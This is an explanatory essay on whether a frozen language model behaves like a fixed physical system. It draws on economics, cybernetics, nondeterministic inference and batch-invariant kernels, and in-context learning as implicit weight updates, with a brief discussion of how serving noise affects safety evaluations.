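# Is a trained AI model a fixed system? Frozen weights and adaptation in deployment

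## What stays fixed in a trained model, and why that suggests physics

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Large language models, the networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, work on text and typically have billions of weights or more.

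When training ends, the developer saves the model's weights and puts the model into use. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it ordinarily reads the weights without changing them. A model whose weights stay the same during use is called frozen. A frozen model is a single mathematical function, and anyone who has the file can copy it, run it today and run it again in ten years. This suggests an analogy with a physical system, whose laws can be discovered by experiment and still hold tomorrow. An economy, by contrast, is made up of people who change their behavior when policies and expectations change. How well the analogy with physics holds depends on what exactly stays fixed.

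Inference starts from the context, which is all the text that the model has at one moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or notes that the surrounding software has fetched. From the context the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A small program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This step is sampling. The new token joins the end of the context, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Computers generate their random draws from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. The whole procedure therefore fits into one line:

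y = f(θ, x, r)

Here θ is the weights, x the context, r the random seed and y the output. The function f is the fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that use the weights, together with the sampling loop. The formula leaves out the small numerical differences between runs that commercial servers add. The mathematics paper *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) similarly defines a large language model as a function with parameters θ, from strings of tokens to probabilities for the next one. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs*, calls a language model a function from strings of words to continuations.

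Developers and evaluators rely on a model staying fixed when they test it before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. An evaluator tests a model and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model. The report stays relevant because users get the same model that the evaluator tested. Developers do update their models, but in discrete steps, and each new version can go through the same sequence. Companies disclose little about how often they release updates, so users cannot be sure that they are using the same model from one day to the next.

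### The argument in four premises

No single author seems to have made the full case for treating a frozen model the way physicists treat their objects. This section reconstructs that case from the work of several writers.

1. The rule does not change. The weights θ and the procedure f are the same at every use, so any difference between two outputs comes from the context or the seed.
2. Experimenters can copy the system and reset it. They can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point and change one word of the context each time.
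3. Experimenters can read every internal value and alter it.
4. The rule does not respond to theories about it. Publishing a prediction about the model leaves θ as it was.

These premises seem to imply that careful experiments on a frozen model can reveal laws that still hold after release. Forecasting the model's behaviour would then be more like physics than economics.

The second and third premises have the most support in the literature, largely from people who compare artificial networks with brains. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that researchers have all the information about a network trained to recognise photographs and can run any experiment on it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists access to every weight and every activation (the intermediate values a network computes) among the main differences from neuroscience. A neuron may also fire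 differently in two identical experiments, whereas *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that experimenters decide how much randomness to inject into an artificial network. Both premises hold only for people who have the weights, since a customer using a model through a company's website can't look inside it or fix its random seed.

In current science, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) come closest to the whole argument in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They observe that deep learning exposes its own "equations of motion", since researchers know the architecture, data, objective and update rule, and can record every weight and activation during training. They think a theory is hard to develop because the system is complex, not because its workings are hidden. They expect a "learning mechanics" to emerge, along the lines of classical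 or statistical mechanics. But their subject is training, when the weights change. The argument from frozen weights concerns what a model does after the weights stop changing, which a good theory of training would not necessarily explain.

Greenspan (2025), in *Is AI Physical?*, asks more generally whether physics can help us study AI. He is hopeful, mainly because physicists have long experience relating a system's small-scale description to its large-scale behaviour, an argument that doesn't depend on frozen weights. He also warns that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, and that simple assumptions may fail on messy web data. The pseudonymous writer janus drew a different analogy. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* summarises it, a language model plays out texts much as physics plays out events according to physical law. *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*,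 an essay on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, makes the boldest claim, that AI systems are not black boxes and that physics can explain them like any other physical system. This is an opinion, and the interesting work is in examining the premises it would need.

### Why an economy is different

The later premises are far from true of an economy. Nobody can copy an economy, reset it to an earlier year, or read off what its households expect. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), one of the best-known papers in macroeconomics, is about the failure of the fourth premise.

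Economists of the time used large statistical models to advise governments. Lucas wrote their common form as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x the policies and other outside forces, e a random shock, and θ a list of numbers that describe how households and firms respond. The likeness to the formula for a frozen model is close, down to the letter θ. To compare two policies, an economist estimated θ from past data, fed each policy in as x, and compared the results. This works only if θ stays put when the policy changes. Lucas argued that it will not, because θ summarises decisions that people make in the light of what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect.

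His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The big models implied that a government could buy permanently lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model in which the curve shows up in the data and yet offers no such bargain. Suppliers in many separate markets see the price of their own good but not the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether demand for their good has gone up, which would make it worth producing more, or whether all prices are rising together, which would not. They split the difference, and the result is

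output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 per cent, so suppliers expect 2 per cent. A year of 4 per cent inflation then lifts output 1 per cent above trend, and a statistician who studies such years will find a dependable trade-off. If the government makes 4 per cent the norm, suppliers come to expect it, and the same inflation no longer lifts output. The slope b also changes, because it depends on the share of a price rise that suppliers attribute to their own market, and that share falls as general inflation becomes more erratic.

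Errors of this kind can be large. Lucas worked through the example of an investment tax credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. If firms know the pattern, switching the credit on has roughly 4.5 times the effect predicted by the standard method, which treats the credit as permanent and so misses the rush to invest before it ends. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower the figure somewhat. He did not deny that the big models forecast the next few quarters well, but he argued that this success is no evidence about what happens under a new policy.

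A frozen model's θ is a file that an announcement cannot alter, but the announcement can still affect the model's behaviour if it reaches the context. *General Social Agents* (2025), which uses language models as stand-ins for people in social science experiments, suggests that such agents are less open to Lucas's critique than older simulations, if they are open to it at all. The older simulations respond to a new policy by rules that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas a language model can take in the text of the policy and work out a response. This is useful for imitating people, but it makes the model harder to forecast, because the fourth premise is true of the rule and can still be false of the behaviour. For example, if a web search brings a published theory about the model into x, the output may change even though θ does not.

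### Fixed rules, changing behaviour, untried inputs

A small function shows how this is possible. Let f return the mean of the numbers in its context. The same code returns 10 after "10, 10, 10" and 2 after "2, 2, 2". An experimenter who tested it only on tens might conclude that it always returns 10 and confirm this a million times, but that law would fail once the inputs had a different mean. The law that it returns the mean would still hold. The first premise therefore guarantees that some lasting description of a frozen model exists, namely f and θ themselves, but not that the regularity an evaluator has noticed is part of it. Language models also adapt to examples in their context without any change to their weights, in far richer ways than averaging.

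Alan Turing addressed the same puzzle in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that a learning machine may seem paradoxical because a machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever its history, and so cannot change. He accepted that the full rules are "time-invariant", but said that learning changes lesser rules, which are valid only for a time. "It answers 10" is a rule of this kind. Turing compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change under it while it stays in place.

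The argument has a second gap, because a deterministic system is not necessarily predictable. With the seed fixed, a frozen model is deterministic, so the same context gives the same output. Turing thought that machines with a finite number of distinct states were unusually easy to predict. Laplace imagined predicting the whole universe from the position and velocity of every particle, but a tiny error in that starting data can grow until the prediction is wrong about whether an avalanche kills someone a year later. A digital machine does not amplify errors like this, since a voltage slightly off its proper value still counts as the same digit. Given the machine's full table of states, a second computer can work out what it will do.

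Yet Turing also described a program of his own on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. The program was deterministic, so anyone with the code could run it to get the answer, but a record of past answers alone was no help with a new input. The protection against small errors does not help here either, because a prompt with one word altered is a different input, and a deterministic machine need not give similar outputs for similar inputs. Greenspan similarly argues that sensitivity to initial conditions prevents anyone from listing all the ways an AI agent could interact with the world.

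A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) both treat a language model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. The later paper counts the entire context as the state, so a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of up to K tokens give about T^K states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of only 1,000 tokens, that is around 10^4,699. Most of these are gibberish, so the paper proposes a smaller estimate, T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of continuations that make sense at each step. If b is 10, that still leaves about 10^1,004 contexts. A table listing the next-state probabilities for every context exists mathematically, but it is too large to ever fill in.

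A defender of the argument can reply that physicists do not fill in the table either. W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), considered a cluster of 20,000 stars. Newton's theory determines every orbit in principle, but the calculation is hopeless and the numbers would be of little use. It is more sensible to ask whether the cluster will contract to a ball or spread into a disc. Perhaps there are similar questions about language models.

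I think this is the right reply as far as it goes, but it runs into a difference in what people want to know.

Simon and colleagues expect their mechanics to yield coarse statistics and accurate predictions of the average case. They place it at the opposite end of a scale from the "psychology" of models, meaning their capabilities, personality and goals, with the study of internal mechanisms in between. Safety questions tend to sit at the psychological end and to concern rare cases, since one disastrous action in ten million matters even if the model behaves well on average. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls for using renormalisation, a technique from physics for working out which small-scale details still matter at larger scales, to close this gap. It leaves developing the tools to future work.

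*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) also points out that researchers can know every low-level detail of a network and still struggle to find a satisfying explanation.

### Counting the rest of the state

So far the system has been a model alone. What people use is a deployed system: the model together with its memory, its tools, the surrounding software, its users and the process by which the developer updates it. Two more formulas cover the parts that carry something over from one use to the next. If m(t) is the stored memory at step t, then

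m(t+1) = U(m(t), x(t), y(t))

where U is the software that decides what to keep from each exchange. Later contexts include material from m. If the developer also keeps training the model on data from its use, then

θ(t+1) = V(θ(t), usage data)

where V is the training procedure. For a frozen model, V simply returns the old weights. The difference between the two formulas has practical weight. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from weights reliably.

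If the averaging function has a memory that keeps every number a user has sent, a user who sends 10 three times and then 2 gets the answers 10, 10, 10 and 8. A new user who sends 2 gets 2. Anyone who sees only the latest message and the answer will conclude that the function treats identical inputs differently or that somebody has changed it, but the function is the same and only the contents of its memory differ.

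Ashby described this situation with two observers of one machine. The first sees all of its parts and can predict its behaviour from its present state. The second cannot see one of the parts, and cannot predict the machine from the present state of the rest. But the hidden part depends on an earlier input, so the second observer can predict the machine again by taking that input into account, and will report that the machine has a memory. Each observer is right about the system they can see. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Memory* makes the general claim that systems that seem to depend on their history are "merely incompletely observed".

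We can treat changing weights the same way, by putting everything that can change over time into a single state, s = (θ, m, and whatever else matters). Each step runs f, then U, then V, which together form a fixed rule that maps s(t), the new input and the seed to s(t+1). If engineers rewrite U, the state should also include U's code and the engineers, and it can include users too. Ashby showed that two determinate machines, when each affects the other only through its inputs, form one larger determinate machine whose state is the pair of their states. If we keep adding to the state, it eventually describes the whole universe, as Laplace imagined.

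An economy passes this test as easily as a language model does. In Lucas's small model, the suppliers follow the same rule throughout, while their expectation of inflation changes. If the state includes those expectations, the Phillips curve becomes stable. Lucas took a similar approach in his own remedy, replacing the fixed θ with a function θ(λ), where λ describes the policy in force, and proposing that economists estimate the function. A pendulum and an economy can therefore both be described by a fixed rule, but they differ in which parts of the state a forecaster can know and hold constant.

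A frozen model with an empty memory does very well on that measure. The developer knows θ exactly, can fix r, and can choose x. If the model has a stored memory, the developer can copy its current contents and rerun a test from them, but cannot know what a user will have put there in six months. If training continues, the developer can save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at one moment), but next month's weights depend on conversations that have not happened. Nobody can copy or reset the users. Action in the physical world reduces the developer's control further. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* argues that sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), dry runs, rollbacks and faithful offline tests turn from guarantees into estimates once a model controls a body.

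### Forecasting what nobody can test

All this matters most where a direct test would be too dangerous. A developer can't responsibly give a model real access to a power grid's safety controls to see whether it would disable them, so the developer has to predict this from the model's behavior in safer situations. Engineers do something similar with bridges. They load steel samples until the samples break, then use the results to calculate how much load a bridge can bear. They don't need to collapse the bridge, because the same laws of mechanics apply to loads they haven't tested.

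Frozen weights supply part of what that method needs. The weights θ are the same in the laboratory and at the power grid, so the developer need not worry that the model has changed in between. But the context at the grid is new, and unless some law connects it to the tested contexts, the developer is in the position of Turing's challenger with a list of past replies. A simulated grid helps to the extent that the model's behaviour does not depend on the differences between the simulation and the real grid.

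One shortcut for predicting a model's behaviour is to ask the model what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested this by comparing models' predictions about their own behaviour with their predictions about capable AI assistants in general, and with the predictions of a separate model acting as an outside analyst. The self-predictions reflected a general theory of how AI behaves and contained little information specific to the model. Further training on records of a model's own behaviour could improve its self-predictions, but only for the behaviour in those records, and the training also changed that behaviour. Because this training changes θ, the improved predictions are about a different model from the one the developer started with.

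## One prompt run a thousand times

The simplest prediction about a frozen model is that it will give the same answer to the same prompt. Random sampling normally prevents this, but a user can often turn it off by setting to zero the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The software then always picks the most probable token, so the seed r no longer matters and the formula for a frozen model simplifies to y = f(θ, x).

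Horace He tested this directly in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The weights and the prompt were the same throughout. The lab then replaced some of the low-level routines that do the model's arithmetic, ran the test again, and got 1,000 identical completions.

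### How other people's requests change the answer

The trouble starts with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real hardware rounds in binary, but the effect is the same. Thinking Machines Lab summed one list of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

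Running a language model involves a vast number of such sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with traffic. The processor runs small programs called kernels, each of which performs one operation on the batch, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernel libraries split up the work differently for different batch sizes, because the fastest way to split it depends on how many requests there are.

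*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with a row of four numbers and a chip with two processing units. If the row arrives alone, the kernel splits it between the units so that neither sits idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive together, there is enough work for both units without splitting, so each unit takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic but can differ in the last digit after rounding.

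This usually does no harm, because the most probable token stays the most probable, but it can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from two runs of the same question. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the second, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64. The software chose the more probable word each time, so the answers diverged there. Every later token depends on that word, so a difference in the last digit of a sum can lead to a different essay. Near-ties are common in reasoning models, which also write long chains of working that an early difference can alter. In the Feynman test, the 992 completions that agreed on Queens must have split many more times in the remaining 900 tokens.

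The formula therefore needs another variable:

y = f(θ, x, r, b)

Here b is the state of the batch. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula, where b covers the other requests in the batch, the request's position among them, and how much of the prompt the server has already processed and stored. They call a system batch-invariant if the output is the same for every b.

In the simple case, only the size and shape of the batch matter, not what other users wrote. Other users' text can matter in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) points out that when those sub-networks have limited capacity, a token's route can depend on what other users' requests contain. Exact arithmetic would not remove that dependence. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, but its 1,000 identical answers suggest that its routing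 did not depend on other requests in the test.

### Why parallel threads are the wrong explanation

A popular alternative explanation is the way the chip schedules threads. A graphics processor runs thousands of threads at once. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the results are added in whatever order the threads finish, which nobody controls. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to this scheduling.

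Thinking Machines Lab accepts that some kernels behave like this, but found that computing the next token's probabilities from a context typically uses none of them. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave the same bits every time, even with all the threads running in parallel. Changing the batch size did change the result. Multiplying one row on its own gave a different result from multiplying the same row in a batch of 2,048, though each result was repeatable.

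There are exceptions. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes an experiment on Nvidia's GH200 chips in which a rerun of the same computation matched bit for bit at only 30 per cent of positions. The experimenters traced the fault to one routine in an Nvidia software library. Disabling it made reruns identical and did not slow decoding.

The comparison with physics depends on which explanation is right. A race between threads would come out differently each time, however carefully the operator set up the run, but an operator can record batch size and hold it constant. An ordinary server returns the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests. It looks random only to a user who, like Ashby's second observer, cannot see part of the system.

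### What repeatability costs

A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the four-number example, it always computes (a + b) + (c + d), even when both units are busy and splitting the sum only adds work. Attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens, is harder to make invariant. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into however many equal pieces suit the current load. The invariant kernel fixes the piece size instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

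To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from a smaller model on one processor. The job took 26 seconds with the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel. Within weeks SGLang, a rival program, had a deterministic mode with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

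The slowdown can be much larger on big models. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut the number of tokens served per second by up to 74 per cent. Their own system keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch shape. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to 256 places while the model generates answers. This raised throughput by 15 to 324 per cent over the batch-invariant mode, but the system wastes most of its computation when few users are active. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, then checks the tokens using a fixed order of addition and regenerates any that fail.

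The general method with the least overhead so far may be that of Xin and colleagues, from November 2026. They found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because serving software switches between kernels as the load changes. Their system chooses the kernels in advance for the expected traffic. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels in training and serving its model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the attention kernel's overhead during text generation as "negligible".

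Most users still run models without a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* says its mode is in beta and must be switched on by the operator. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also lists its mode as disabled by default. Customers of commercial services depend on what the provider runs. Anthropic's documentation warns that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0. OpenAI offers a seed setting on a "best effort" basis, along with a code that identifies its server configuration. That configuration may change a few times a year, according to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, so the procedure f can change while θ stays the same. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* adds that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the code both match.

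The deterministic modes can also fail. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call inference deterministic only if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state always produce exactly the same raw scores for every next token, down to the last bit, however the server batches requests, splits long prompts or reuses earlier work. They tested four configurations of the vLLM and SGLang modes. Three of the four passed every comparison on Llama 3.1-8B, but all four failed in every category on Gemma3-4B. The team then built a serving engine with machine-checked proofs that these server choices cannot alter the scores, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than the default.

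That strongly supports the physics view, because repeatability becomes a theorem about the system, with stated assumptions, rather than only a regularity in the data. The theorem holds for one configuration at a time. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee excludes changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of processors sharing the model, because each can alter the arithmetic. Two laboratories with deterministic servers could therefore each get 1,000 identical answers about Feynman, but with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace in one laboratory and "New York City" in the other.

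### How much the noise matters

On a large test, the random variation nearly cancels out, so a model's overall score is easier to predict than its exact wording. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load, with standard settings and temperature 0. The wording changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy changed by 0.3 percentage points.

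Scores vary more on small tests of reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, under 12 combinations of batch size, processor type and number of processors. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. When they did the arithmetic in a 32-bit format, which rounds far less, the variation on that test disappeared.

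Changing the serving software can affect results more than changing the load. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran identical weights on five serving programs and a reference program, one request at a time, and found gaps of up to 16.6 points on the same test. Part of this came from the programs' default settings for processing token probabilities rather than from rounding. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) traces some differences between programs to the way they format prompts or convert the weights. Such differences are changes to f, x or even θ, and an evaluator can find and correct them.

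Noise matters for safety if it changes what a model agrees to do. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared small models' responses to the same prompts, many of them harmful requests, at different batch sizes. Automatic scoring flagged 63 apparent changes of behaviour. Kadadekar read them and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16 per cent. In a rerun of 55 flagged cases, 22 changed again with standard vLLM and none with its batch-invariant mode. A wider comparison of 15 models, scored automatically, gave rates from zero to 2.39 per cent.

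Ordinary random sampling appears to be a bigger source of inconsistency. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an average flip rate between refusing and complying of 7.8 per cent at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1, and estimates that a single run misclassifies 7.6 per cent of prompts. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so their rates are not directly comparable. Even so, running each prompt only once is probably a bigger problem for an evaluation than ignoring batch size.

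### What a thousand identical answers leave out

The more of the Feynman answer a forecast covered, the less reliable it would have been. A forecast of the birth date would have been right in all 1,000 runs and a forecast of "Queens, New York" in 992, but even the best possible forecast of the full text would have been wrong in 922. With batch-invariant kernels, the full text can be forecast as reliably as the birth date, provided that somebody has already run that exact prompt on that exact system.

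They help much less with a prompt that nobody has run. A rounding error is about the smallest disturbance possible in the computation, and it was enough to produce 80 different texts. Changing a word of the prompt will usually disturb the probabilities far more. Deterministic serving doesn't reduce this sensitivity, but it removes one way of noticing it, because after the first run the other 999 add no information. Queens and New York City still have nearly equal probabilities, but the evaluator sees only one of them.

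This noise can be useful. Kadadekar found that models whose wording changed more with batch size also had refusals that flipped more often, with a correlation of 0.91, and suggests using unstable wording as a warning sign. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether, in favour of studying the whole distribution of a model's outputs.

SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a different seed for each run, so an evaluator can draw 1,000 varied answers at an ordinary temperature and later reproduce every one. This gives a repeatable estimate of how often the model produces each answer to the prompt.

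## Learning from examples without changing the weights

The Feynman test used the same prompt every time. In ordinary use, the material around a question keeps changing, and a frozen model responds to it. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that lists "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". A language model will usually continue with "dog", although nobody has told it to translate. In this process, called in-context learning, examples in the context change how the model handles the next input while the weights stay the same. For a forecaster, it matters whether the change follows a rule that a tester can discover in advance.

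Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a new task from the examples or only recognised an old one. Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving language out. They built a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, with 9.5 million weights, and trained it from scratch on made-up arithmetic. Each training prompt used a different linear function, which multiplied 20 input numbers by 20 coefficients and added up the results. The prompt listed random inputs with their outputs, but not the coefficients, and the network had to predict the output for the next input. Training covered 32 million such functions. The team then froze the weights and gave the network prompts based on new functions.

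It takes 20 examples to determine 20 unknown coefficients, and with that many, least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line, has no error. On a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1, the frozen network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memory of the training functions cannot explain this, because even the closest of the 32 million would have left an error of about 0.2, so the weights must contain a procedure for learning.

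That procedure works only within limits. When the team tripled the size of the inputs, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Tripling the coefficients instead raised it only to 0.028. Real least squares would have had no error in either case. If a tester had seen only ordinary inputs and concluded that the network does least squares, that conclusion would have held for millions of functions that were not in the training data, but it would have been badly wrong for large inputs.

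A network can also learn a procedure that no one knows. Garg and colleagues trained another network on small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. With its weights frozen, it learned a new tree from 100 examples with an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when the team simplified the inputs for it. Researchers have no good general account of how to learn such trees efficiently, so the network's weights contained a better method than the team could have written down.

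### One attention layer as one step of training

For linear functions, one candidate for the procedure is gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can perform the equivalent of such a step on the examples in its context without changing its own weights.

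A small case shows how. Suppose the context holds the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is what goes with x = 3. The hidden rule is y = 2x. A learner that uses gradient descent guesses a rule y = wx, starts from a slope w of 0, and measures its error as half the sum of the squared misses:

L(w) = ½ [(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)²]

With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent is

new w = w − 0.1 × [(w × 1 − 2) × 1 + (w × 2 − 4) × 2]

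At w = 0, the expression in square brackets equals −2 − 8 = −10, so the new slope is 1.0 and the prediction at x = 3 is 3.0.

An attention layer can get the same number without ever computing a slope. For every token, the layer produces a key and a value, and for the current token also a query. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Let the keys be the old x's, the values the old y's and the query the new x, with 0.1 as an overall scale. The layer then computes

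0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.0

The two calculations agree for any set of examples. One gradient descent step from a slope of zero gives a slope of 0.1 × Σ yᵢxᵢ, and multiplying that by the new x gives 0.1 × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). Attention computes the same sum by multiplying each xᵢ by the new x before adding up the terms, so it never stores the slope as a weight, as gradient descent does.

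Each further step halves the slope's remaining distance to 2, giving slopes of 1.5 and then 1.75, and the prediction rises to 4.5 and then 5.25, approaching 6. Each additional transformer layer can perform one more step.

The proof by von Oswald and colleagues covers any number of inputs and outputs, but only for linear attention, which omits the softmax, a normalisation that standard attention applies to the scores. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, so the team trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs each. Apart from a difference in scale, the trained weights closely matched the ones in the proof. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and gradient descent made similar errors, which is good evidence that they were following the same procedure. Five-layer networks did better than five steps of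 plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps.

Other researchers dispute the identification. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the small case above, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5. Dividing 10 by 5 gives the line's slope, 2, in one step, and so the correct prediction of 6. The two accounts therefore differ on how fast a network of a given depth approaches the answer. Either would suit a forecaster, since both describe a fixed procedure that turns examples into predictions.

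### A context as a temporary change of weights

The regression studies explain what special networks do with special prompts. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something that applies to any context. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and in each block an attention layer feeds a small conventional network whose first operation is to multiply by a weight matrix W. Write A(x) for the attention layer's output when the model sees only the current token x, and A(C, x) for its output when the context C comes first. The block with the context then gives exactly the same output as a block without it whose weights are W + ΔW, where

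ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²  and  δ = A(C, x) − A(x)

This is easy to check with single numbers in place of the matrices. Let W be 4, and let the attention output be 2 without the context and 3 with it. Then δ = 1 and ΔW = (4 × 1) × 2 / 2² = 2. The original weight with the context gives 4 × 3 = 12, and the altered weight without it gives (4 + 2) × 2 = 12. In a real model, A(x) is a long list of numbers and ΔW is a matrix of rank one, meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row. It is the smallest of many changes to W that would give the same output.

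The theorem applies only when A(x) is not zero, because the formula divides by its squared length. The formula also leaves out the connections that carry a block's input around its layers. Including them requires a second adjustment, to a list of numbers that the block adds to its result. Most importantly, each ΔW is correct for only one token. If another token has attention outputs of 5 and 6, it needs a change of 0.8 instead of 2. Dherin and colleagues therefore say that no single fixed change of weights can in general replace a context exactly, although they found an approximate one for a small regression model by fitting it to up to 100 sample queries.

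The model's weights never actually change in this way. The theorem shows that its output is the same as if they had, which is true even for a network with random weights that can learn nothing. Evidence that the implied changes amount to learning therefore has to come from experiments. Dherin and colleagues compared the implied changes with those that real training makes on the same examples, and found that the two pointed in much the same direction and reduced the error at a similar pace. These experiments used only linear regression.

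In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to the designs of current models, including mixture-of-experts models, and tested it on Google's Gemma 3. They prompted the model for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the prompt and altered the weights instead, recalculating the change before every token. The altered model produced the same text as the original, with almost exactly the same probabilities. The calculation is unstable in low-precision number formats, so the match also depends on numerical precision.

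All this makes frozen weights less reassuring. A developer might insist on new tests after any change to θ, yet for each token of output, a prompt has the same effect as some change to θ. Whether to call the model fixed then depends partly on how we choose to describe the system, as it did with the averaging function's memory. The remaining difference is that a real update stays in the file, while the implied one lasts only as long as the context.

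### Whether large language models learn this way

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the regression networks were trained only on lists of examples followed by a question, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and picks up in-context learning along the way. The existence of weights that perform gradient descent does not show that ordinary training produces them. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, the proof's weights would have zeros in more than 99.99 per cent of the entries of two key matrices, a far higher share than in the real matrices.

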